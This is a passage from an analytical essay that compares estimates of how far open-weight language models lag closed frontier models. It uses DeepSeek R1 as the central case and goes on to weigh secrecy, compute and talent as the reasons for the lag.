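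Part of the difference arises because they count in opposite directions. Raschka starts from the day an open-weight model's weights became public and looks back to the first day any publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. Cloutier and colleagues start from the closed model and look forward to the first open-weight model that reaches its score.

These two rules can give different but correct answers even on the same test. Suppose the best closed model scores 60 until September, when a new one scores 80. In January an open-weight model scores 65. Counting back from that model gives a lag of 130 days, because the September model was the first to reach 65. If the next open-weight model reaches 80 in late May, counting forward from the September model gives a lag of 258 days.

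The example also shows that the 130-day lag gives little information about R1's score. A lag measured from 12 September to 20 January means only that R1 scored higher than every closed model released before o1-preview, and no higher than the better of the two models OpenAI released on 12 September. R1 could have scored well below that model and still have been 130 days behind.

The choice of tests explains the rest. Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The company's *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory, a statistical method developed for examinations. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so it can compare models from different years.

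Cloutier and colleagues argue that no single set of tests suits every period, because developers improve their models on a popular test until it no longer distinguishes between them. They divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and chose tests for each. They scaled the results on each test so that the era's best was 100, then averaged across tests with equal weights. When R1 came out, it was 12.1 points behind o1 on this measure.

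The tests for the reasoning era included AIME, on which R1 and o1 were level, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of esoteric doctoral-level questions. R1 was weaker on questions that depend on knowledge. In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and 30.1% on the factual questions of SimpleQA, while o1 scored 79.2% and 47.0%. If the higher score on each test is scaled to 100, R1 averages 82 and o1 averages 99.6. R1 had caught up on AIME, but adding one test of factual knowledge puts it almost 18 points behind.

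The length of the catch-up also depends on the starting date. A figure of 8.5 months fits a count from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released only o1-preview and o1-mini. The May update came 174 days, or 5.7 months, after OpenAI released the full o1 in December.

For mathematics and competitive programming, 130 days is the better estimate, because R1 matched even the full o1 in both. For o1 as a general model, 6 to 8.5 months seems fairer.

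### Whether open-weight models now catch up faster

Cloutier and colleagues see a regular trend in which each era's first closed model keeps its lead for half as long as the one before. GPT-3.5's lead lasted 19.7 months, from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to the release of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The lead lasted 8.5 months for o1 and 4.8 months for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable agent, until Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026.

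Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which closed model is chosen to start each era. In the agent era, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the chosen tests, and an open-weight model took six months to pass it. If GPT-5.2 is the starting point, the catch-up time fell by about 30% between the last two eras, well short of half.

One catch-up in the early era took much less than 19.7 months. GPT-4o came out in May 2024. About seven and a half months later, in December, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5, which Cloutier and colleagues count as a match. Open-weight models therefore took slightly less time to match GPT-4o than to match o1.

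#### Public and private tests

*How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, finds the opposite trend, with the gap smallest around R1's release and growing since. It uses about 110 data points from nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are not openly available. By May 2026 the gap was roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones.

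The study sets thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. For o1-preview and R1 this gives about 4.3 months, the same 130 days as before. But when an open-weight model crosses several thresholds at once, the study counts a gap for each, including those that closed models crossed much earlier. Suppose one closed model passes 20% in January, another passes 25% in June, and an open-weight model passes both marks in October. The study records gaps of nine and four months, while Raschka would record only the four. This helps explain why its figures are higher than his.

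The difference between public and private tests probably reflects how developers train their models. Open developers may have used leaked questions or exercises that closely resemble a well-known test. Closed developers can do this too, but the study suggests that they have more data from paying customers and care less about benchmark scores.

Some of the private tests may exaggerate the gap, however. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. To test closed models on the ARC puzzles, the organisers have to send the questions to the companies that built the models. Testers also often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, to make the first selection of data points sound enough to include, and overruled it in some cases, always to admit more data.

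#### One model with two very different lags

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, and published the results on 1 May. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about as capable as GPT-5 and about eight months behind the American frontier. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as models released two months earlier.

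The scores below compare it with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 78 days before.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private questions (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench, non-public (translating programs) | 44% | 60% |

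DeepSeek's model was level or ahead on the science and mathematics tests, whose questions are public, and 16 or 17 points behind on the two tests whose questions developers could not readily see. CAISI chose its overall set of tests in advance, so it did not pick them to get this result. But those two tests also cover different skills, so a real weakness in programming and abstract reasoning could explain part of the difference.

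To turn such scores into a lag, CAISI used a simple form of item response theory. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. On the scale CAISI reports, every 200 points triple a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points and Opus 4.6 had 999. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time. GPT-5.5, with 1,260 points, would succeed about 93% of the time.

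DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is shortest on another public index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts the model 2.2 months behind on this index, the smallest gap in the data. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3, just before R1, and then shrank to between about two and three and a half months. yaroslavvb acknowledges that the index separates older models less reliably because it emphasises tests that are hard for today's models.

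#### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a great deal. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap had briefly closed just before OpenAI reopened it by releasing o1-preview and o1-mini.

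Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first five months of 2026. It calculated the lag for each day and took the mean. The lag is smallest on the day an open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. In Raschka's latest figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind.

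Epoch AI's four-month average also depends on a lenient definition of catching up. It repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark data and recalculated every model's score. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If it had required a higher score on the full data, the average would have been six months.

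R1's May update scored 142.2 in the 2026 edition of the index, and o1 scored 142.8. The two models would almost certainly count as equal under the lenient rule, but under the strict rule DeepSeek had still not caught up.

The rise from 3.5 to 4 months is too small to show that the gap grew, especially because Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates. Epoch AI also warned that its figures probably understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

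The lag has been longer in narrower fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly (published in September 2026) and six to seven months in computer security (published on 16 October). AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had measured four to seven months in computer security that summer. It had found six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, so by its measurements the gap narrowed, at least in this field.

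| Measurement | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | May 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | May 2026 | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| yaroslavvb, general index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
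| AISI, computer security | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent tests | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Epoch AI, computer security | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |

R1's 4.3 months would fall well within the range of these figures. Some recent open-weight models have come closer to the frontier than R1 did on public indices, but they seem to be further behind on private tests. The private tests deserve more weight because they are hard to train for, but they have the access and hosting problems described above. The evidence doesn't establish a steady trend in either direction.

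One extrapolation of the gap has already failed. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a line of best fit to predict that the gap would reach zero on the date in its title. Doubleword warned that the line came from a single benchmark. On 3 December, Raschka measured the gap at 93 days.

A high score also doesn't necessarily make an open-weight model as useful as a closed one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose for the agent era, but SemiAnalysis's own staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. Raschka put Kimi K3 95 days behind.

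### When other companies released reasoning models

Money did not decide the order in which companies followed OpenAI. If it had, we would expect Google, Meta and the best-funded American start-ups to have been first. The table counts months from o1-preview. Most of the later dates come from Epoch AI's records, and Meta's comes from the 2026 edition.

| Company | Model | Date | Days after o1-preview |
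|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | k0-math | 16 November 2024 | 65 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 27 November 2024 | 76 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
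| Mistral | Magistral | 10 June 2025 | 271 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 573 |

Two start-ups, Moonshot and DeepSeek, showed reasoning models before Google did, and DeepSeek released R1 before xAI or Anthropic had released anything comparable. xAI had plenty of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1 and its base model. Meta, one of the richest companies in the industry, was the slowest in the table, taking more than a year and a half.

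A release date shows when a company chose to publish, which may be long after it had a working model. In November 2024, another commenter in *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* asked why Google and Anthropic had released nothing, since DeepSeek was unlikely to have more computing power or better researchers than both. The commenter suggested that the two companies might be working through safety concerns, or that Anthropic might already be using an unreleased reasoning model to improve Claude. The thread contains no evidence for either idea.

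The table also mixes previews with finished products. A company can put an experimental mathematics model online quickly, but a general assistant for paying customers needs more work. Some of the later models also surpassed o1. In Epoch AI's 2025 index, o1 scored 140.6 and R1's May update 139.6, while the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.1. In the 2026 index, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1, within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which was released a month earlier.

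So richer companies were not faster to show a first reasoning model, but at least one, Google, was soon well ahead of DeepSeek. Epoch AI calculates that since 2023 Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. R1's 4.3-month lag would be close to the minimum.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

A later catch-up in mathematics also took a little over four months, like the one from o1-preview to R1. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their models had reached gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. On 27 November, Willison (2025) reported in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* that DeepSeek had released an open-weight model that could do the same.

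This result required more than repeating R1's training, because olympiad contestants have to write proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training problems. The new model, DeepSeekMath-V2, has 685 billion parameters, about as many as R1, and used a large amount of test-time compute. It also achieved a gold-medal score on China's 2024 national olympiad and a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

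The comparison slightly favours DeepSeek, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their results within days of the contest, while DeepSeek had months in which the problems and their solutions were public. But DeepSeek released its model for free under a permissive licence, so anyone with enough hardware could test it on new problems.

### Models that companies have not released

All these measurements start with a public event, usually a release, but a laboratory may have had the model for months by then. OpenAI published the full o1's scores 84 days before it released the model, and 117 days passed between its announcement of o3 and the release. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before it came out, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

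Such delays matter less if both sides have them. If an American and a Chinese laboratory each wait two months before releasing a model, the gap between their releases equals the gap between their discoveries. But if closed laboratories start waiting longer, open-weight models will appear to catch up even if their developers are no faster. For example, if the closed developer waits four months and the open-weight developer still waits two, a six-month lead will look like four months.

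Cloutier and colleagues doubt that longer safety testing explains the short lag they found for agents. They note that if Anthropic's Mythos model finished training in mid-February 2026, Anthropic released Fable about 114 days later, well below GPT-4's 218 days. The comparison covers only two models, and one of its dates is assumed. It also leaves out models that companies never release, and Epoch AI cites such models as one reason its own estimates may be too low.

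## What the cases show about secrets, compute and talent

A company with a new result can keep four things secret: that the result is possible, the general direction that leads to it, the detailed recipe, and the tacit knowledge of its staff. When OpenAI announced o1, it revealed that the result was possible and described the direction in a few sentences. It withheld the recipe, and the tacit knowledge stayed with its staff. People who disagree about whether secrecy protects a lead often have different kinds of secret in mind.

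### What o1's announcement gave away

A follower who knows that a result is possible doesn't have to wonder whether years of work will lead anywhere. OpenAI's leadership didn't have that assurance before o1, and it kept funding research on reasoning even though much of it failed. In late December 2024, just after DeepSeek released V3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it is "(relatively) easy to copy" something that you know works. International Intrigue's *Did China just dethrone OpenAI* quoted the post after R1's release the following month.

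In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the same obstacle in China. He recalled that when ChatGPT came out, investors and large technology companies there thought the gap was too big and chose to work on applications instead. He thought they had enough capital but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for research.

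The timing of the first reasoning models fits this account. Reuters reported on Q* in November 2023, but no rival showed a comparable model in the almost ten months before OpenAI announced o1. Three Chinese companies did so in the eleven weeks after. But base models also improved during 2024, and Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 family in the same month as o1, so some of those companies might have succeeded that autumn even without the announcement.

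The general direction was much less secret. In the July interview, Liang named mathematics and code as the first of DeepSeek's three bets. He compared them to Go, because a program can verify the results and a system can teach itself. A month earlier, in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had listed reinforcement learning, self-play and synthetic data as what the leading laboratories were working on next. OpenAI told readers in its announcement which of several public ideas to pursue, but many still misread it as a hint about tree search.

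Rivals had to find the recipe for themselves. Once DeepSeek had published most of its own, later groups had to discover only the details.

Tacit knowledge takes the longest to acquire, as Liang's account of DeepSeek's attention mechanism shows. A young researcher thought of the design after reviewing how attention mechanisms had evolved. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting it to work.

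| Team | That it was possible | Direction | Recipe | Tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before o1 | had to find | had to find | had to find | built up over years |
| Groups that tried tree search in autumn 2024 | from OpenAI | from OpenAI, but misread | did not find | mostly about search |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot | from OpenAI | from OpenAI and their own work | had to find | partly in place |
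| Groups that repeated R1-Zero in 2025 | from OpenAI and DeepSeek | from DeepSeek | mostly from DeepSeek | had to build |

Alibaba published too little about QwQ for outsiders to place it in the table.

### The case that secrets protect little

Six months before DeepSeek released R1, an interviewer asked Liang whether competitors would quickly copy the attention mechanism DeepSeek had published in May 2024. Liang answered that with disruptive technologies, "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up.

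The best support for Liang's view is that DeepSeek and Moonshot separately found nearly the same method within weeks of each other. A method that can be found this way is unlikely to stay secret for long.

Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, confirmed part of this on 28 January 2025. He congratulated DeepSeek on producing a model at o1's level and wrote that its researchers had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His concession is especially credible because OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of distillation that same week. Chen also thought the public reaction to R1 was overblown, especially about cost, and said OpenAI would put much more compute into both pretraining and reasoning. Three days later, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI would make better models but would have a smaller lead than in previous years.

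Liang told his interviewer that technology has no secrets, "but replication requires time and cost". He said that a competitor could in theory copy Nvidia's chips, but would have to build a team from scratch and catch up with a product that keeps improving. He expected DeepSeek's lasting advantage to come from the know-how its staff accumulate as they work, which suggests that he thought know-how was harder to copy than methods. Liang also had reasons to favour publishing, since he believed that DeepSeek lost nothing by it and that it attracted talented people.

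The convergence of DeepSeek and Moonshot is weak evidence about how hard the recipe was to find, because dozens of groups were trying to reproduce o1. With so many attempts, two could succeed quickly even if each had a low chance. Meta, which had far more money than either company, took much longer.

### The case that secrets protect a good deal

Aschenbrenner expected the opposite of what happened with R1. He estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, which makes them about as important as larger clusters. Until a couple of years earlier, laboratories had published nearly everything, so open models were fairly good. Because the leading laboratories had since stopped publishing, he expected a few American ones to gain an advantage worth 10 to 100 times as much compute, unless the secrets leaked.

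He thought companies could keep such secrets. Many employees need to know the basic idea behind an advance, but probably only dozens need to know the key details, and a company can vet and monitor dozens of people. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

R1 is a fair test of this prediction because reinforcement learning was on Aschenbrenner's list of coming breakthroughs. OpenAI didn't publish its recipe, yet DeepSeek soon matched o1 in mathematics. There is no public evidence that the recipe leaked, and Chen's statement suggests that DeepSeek didn't need a leak.

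Defenders of secrecy can reply that o1 was an unusually easy case, because the method was simple enough to guess from a sentence and OpenAI had advertised that it worked. A trading firm doesn't announce which methods work, so its competitors may see that it makes money but not which strategy earns it. Liang has experience in both fields, since his quantitative hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded DeepSeek.

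Some of Liang's figures also support Aschenbrenner. In July 2024 Liang estimated that China's best laboratories needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently, making four times as much in total. If he was right, the leading laboratories' accumulated methods were worth a fourfold increase in compute, although no single idea accounted for the gap. Liang was giving a rough impression of companies whose methods he could not see, so his estimate is evidence only that he took the gap seriously.

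A later comparison suggests that the first imitation of a method may be far from complete. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist examined how quickly each company's best models had improved on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, but its rate didn't double until late that year. nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic may not have applied reinforcement learning at large scale until then.

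If so, OpenAI held part of its advantage over Anthropic for about a year, much longer than the gap between their first reasoning models. But the data are sparse and noisy, and others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that helped its engineers.

The companies still think secrets are worth keeping. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". A company may be too cautious about what it removes, but Anthropic accepted a less convincing public assessment to keep this information secret.

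### Amodei's argument about compute

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in late January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained R1 mainly by its timing. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every company was still spending little on it, and that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore produce good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model. He called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected it to end quickly as companies increased their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

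Amodei was arguing for tighter American controls on chip exports to China, a policy that would also hold back his company's competitors. Readers can still check each of his premises separately.

The evidence supports the claim that reinforcement learning took little compute. By DeepSeek's figures, turning V3-Base into R1 took about 5.5% as many chip-hours as pretraining. The evidence also fits the condition that the base model must be strong, since the Hong Kong team's training raised AIME scores far more for Qwen models than for a Llama model.

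DeepSeek also had more chips than its reputation suggested. Amodei cited reports that it had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many. ChinaTalk reported an analyst's best guess of the same number. Neither source could confirm it, and DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged only 10,000 older A100 chips. If the 50,000 figure is roughly right, R1 is not evidence of what a laboratory with very few chips could do.

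Amodei considered V3 the more important innovation but thought its low cost was normal for the time. He guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so matching the leading American models of a year earlier should cost about a quarter as much. He put V3 a factor of two below those models on the scaling curve, which meant that a cost eight times lower than theirs would still have been on trend.

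In his essay on DeepSeek, Dario Amodei said little about R1-Zero, the version that learned without worked examples. A reader of the LessWrong copy, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asked whether the large laboratories already knew this would work or whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down. If they did know, DeepSeek had published something its American competitors were keeping secret.

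#### Whether scale separated the companies

Spending on reinforcement learning rose, as Amodei had predicted. OpenAI said in April 2025 that o3 had used about ten times as much training compute as o1. At Grok 4's launch that July, xAI showed that the model had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training for V3.2 had used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining, roughly twice R1's share.

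The extra spending made models more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two models with roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

It is less clear that scale has separated the companies. Open-weight models seem to have taken longer to match o3 than o1, but the o3 figure comes from a general index and the o1 figure from mathematics and programming, so comparing them doesn't show that the gap widened. Several companies can still produce good reasoning models almost two years after Amodei wrote, so the crossover point has lasted longer than he expected.

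Total compute is also a poor guide to which company has the best models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI had used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 3 in early 2025. McCandlish's figure covers single training runs but not the experiments behind them, which may need far more chips. The comparison still suggests that Anthropic had methods that xAI lacked in early 2025.

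#### Chip limits as a spur or a brake

An opposing view is that a shortage of chips helped Chinese engineers by forcing them to find more efficient methods. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made this argument in the week after R1's release and concluded that the controls might be accelerating China's progress. DeepSeek's attention mechanism, which cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount, is a plausible example. But American labs also have strong reasons to save compute, and Amodei doubted that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations.

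Liang has consistently described limited access to chips as a constraint. In 2024 he said that the bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. In a leaked talk to investors in 2026, he called access to compute the main gap between the United States and China, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng breaks his silence*. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also describes DeepSeek as working within hardware limits while planning on a much longer horizon. Liang had a reason to emphasize the shortage to investors, since their money might fix it, but he had said much the same when he was not raising money.

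### How much compute a 130-day lead is worth

Because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, we can express a lead in methods as an amount of compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a follower who is $t$ years behind can make up the difference by using

$$m=g^{t}$$

times as much compute as the leader. OpenAI's 130-day lead over R1 is 0.356 years. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the lead is worth $3^{0.356}$, or about 1.5 times the compute.

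Patel and Han (2026) give a newer, smaller estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of 44.4, or about 1.9 per year. At that rate, a 130-day lead is worth about as much as having 1.25 times the compute.

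The table also converts a lead of fourteen months, the approximate time between the first reports of Q* and R1's release.

| Source of the rate | Yearly factor | 130-day lead | 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 paper by Amodei's team | 1.68 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Patel and Han | 1.9 | 1.25 times | 2.1 times |
| Round figure | 3 | 1.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 3.2 | 1.5 times | 3.8 times |
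| Amodei | 4 | 1.6 times | 5.0 times |

On every estimate, a 130-day lead gives a smaller advantage than the two- to threefold difference in chips that Amodei guessed existed between DeepSeek and the major American companies. The advantage is also far below Aschenbrenner's 10 to 100 times, which would require a lead of two to four years at his own rate.

All of these rates are averages over many improvements, so they hide sudden large gains and fit o1 poorly. Amodei distinguishes frequent small gains of about 1.2 times, medium ones of about two times, and rare ones of about ten times. If reinforcement learning on chains of thought was a tenfold gain for mathematics, OpenAI had a tenfold advantage in mathematics until others found the method, and then lost most of it at once.

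Patel and Han also measured only pretraining, on fairly easy tests, with at most 10¹⁹ operations per model. R1 and its base model used roughly 400,000 times as many. Patel and Han's data came from public sources, so their estimate leaves out whatever the leading laboratories kept secret. The conversion gives a rough sense of size, but the difference between 1.25 times and 1.6 times means little.

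### The people who built R1

The argument from talent is that skilled people matter more than either secrets or chips. The fullest study of DeepSeek's staff is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), from the Hoover Institution and Stanford. It uses OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace the careers of 223 people named on at least one of five DeepSeek papers. Of these, 31 had worked on all five.

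The R1 paper lists 194 contributors, 18 of them core. If those 18 did most of the essential work, R1 needed no more people than Aschenbrenner estimates must know the details of an advance. Four of the 18 had been the core contributors to an earlier DeepSeek paper, and one of those four, Zhihong Shao, was the lead author of the GRPO paper. DeepSeek had therefore kept together people who had already run this kind of training.

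Liang described the staff behind DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model, as mostly new graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university, and said none had returned from overseas. Zegart and Johnston dispute that the company succeeded with inexperienced people. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, and the median among the 31 regular authors was 501. The median for the 265 authors credited on OpenAI's o1 was 338, though a few famous names raised the average to 4,403.

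Citations are a weak measure of skill at training models, since company engineers may publish little. The study also leaves out the GRPO paper, which is probably the best record of who at DeepSeek knew how to do reinforcement learning before R1.

OpenAlex seems to have confused some authors with other researchers of the same name. Zegart and Johnston list a Wenfeng Liang who moved back and forth between China and the United States, while the introduction to Liang's interview describes a career spent in China. They also connect DeepSeek authors with Boston Children's Hospital and other unlikely employers. Such errors would inflate the citation counts and the share of authors with foreign experience. The study found that 111 of 201 authors had worked and trained only at Chinese institutions, but the true number may be higher.

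Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors, 31 of whom signed every paper, the same number as in the earlier count of five papers. If both counts used the same rules, everyone who signed all of the first five papers also signed the next two, although a credit doesn't prove that someone still works at the company. Such stability would preserve tacit knowledge, which Liang expected to give DeepSeek its advantage.

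How DeepSeek managed its staff may have mattered as much as who they were. According to Liang, anyone with an idea could use the training cluster without approval, and the company assigned more resources once an idea showed promise. This would help a team quickly move on from tree search when it gave poor results. But Liang is praising his own management, and no one has compared DeepSeek's speed with that of a similar team run differently.

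### Why one episode cannot separate the causes

DeepSeek had OpenAI's hints, plenty of compute and experienced staff. The university groups that did worse had less compute and experience, and many also guessed wrong about the method. Because no two teams differed in only one respect, we can't separate the effects of secrets, compute and talent by comparing them.

The causes also depend on one another. Suppose a company needs both a recipe and a good base model before it can start its final training run. The total time is then

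$$T=\max(T_{\text{recipe}},\,T_{\text{base}})+T_{\text{final}}.$$

DeepSeek had R1-Lite-Preview working by day 69, so it had some version of the recipe by then. It released V3 on day 105 and R1 on day 130. With these dates, the formula gives 105 + 25 = 130 days. If OpenAI had published its whole recipe in September, $T_{\text{recipe}}$ would have fallen from 69 days to almost nothing, but the total would still have been 130 days.

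The wait for a better base model may explain more of the 130 days between o1's announcement and R1's release than OpenAI's secrecy does. The successful training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took less than twelve days in all. However, DeepSeek had V3-Base before it released V3, and the recipe for a small model may have needed changes for a large one.

Experiments inside laboratories do isolate single causes. ByteDance gained 20 points on AIME by changing the details of training while keeping the same base model. The Hong Kong team used the same recipe on different base models and found large differences between them. These experiments measure how many points each factor adds to a score, but not how many months it adds to a lead, since a company can sometimes make up 20 points in a week by reading someone else's paper.

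### OpenAI's pretraining gains in 2026

A newer case may test secrecy better, because OpenAI has again published a result, but as a curve, which gives rivals much less to work from. On 22 November 2026 the company's chief scientist released a record of how well its base models predict text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

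The measure is log-perplexity, the average of

$$-\log p(\text{next token}\mid\text{preceding text})$$

over a body of text that OpenAI had held back from training. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, going from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 40% to 47%.

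Most of that improvement came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's released models. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress between those two models came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

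The curve shows how well the models predict text, but not what OpenAI changed. OpenAI may have found a new, secret method. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposed a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and, when it fixed the problem, could apply two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. gw cited a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model from about March 2026 combined two years of research. If gw is right, OpenAI may partly have been catching up with competitors that had not had this problem.

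The size of the acceleration is also open to question. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI's newer models divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which can change the score, and the test text is a small sample of the company's own code. Mowshowitz doubted that this explained the result but did not rule it out.

If the gains are real, how long they stay exclusive depends partly on their source. Based on small experiments, Patel and Han attribute about three times as much progress to data as to model design. Better data usually comes from many separate decisions about what to collect, filter and rewrite, and a rival can't guess those from a single sentence the way it could guess o1's method. Such gains would fit Aschenbrenner's argument much better than o1 did.

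Anthropic has published the only comparable record. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented the company's curve on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI released its own. The curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model shows a large fall in loss, according to 机器之心. At least one rival was therefore also making rapid progress in pretraining that year.

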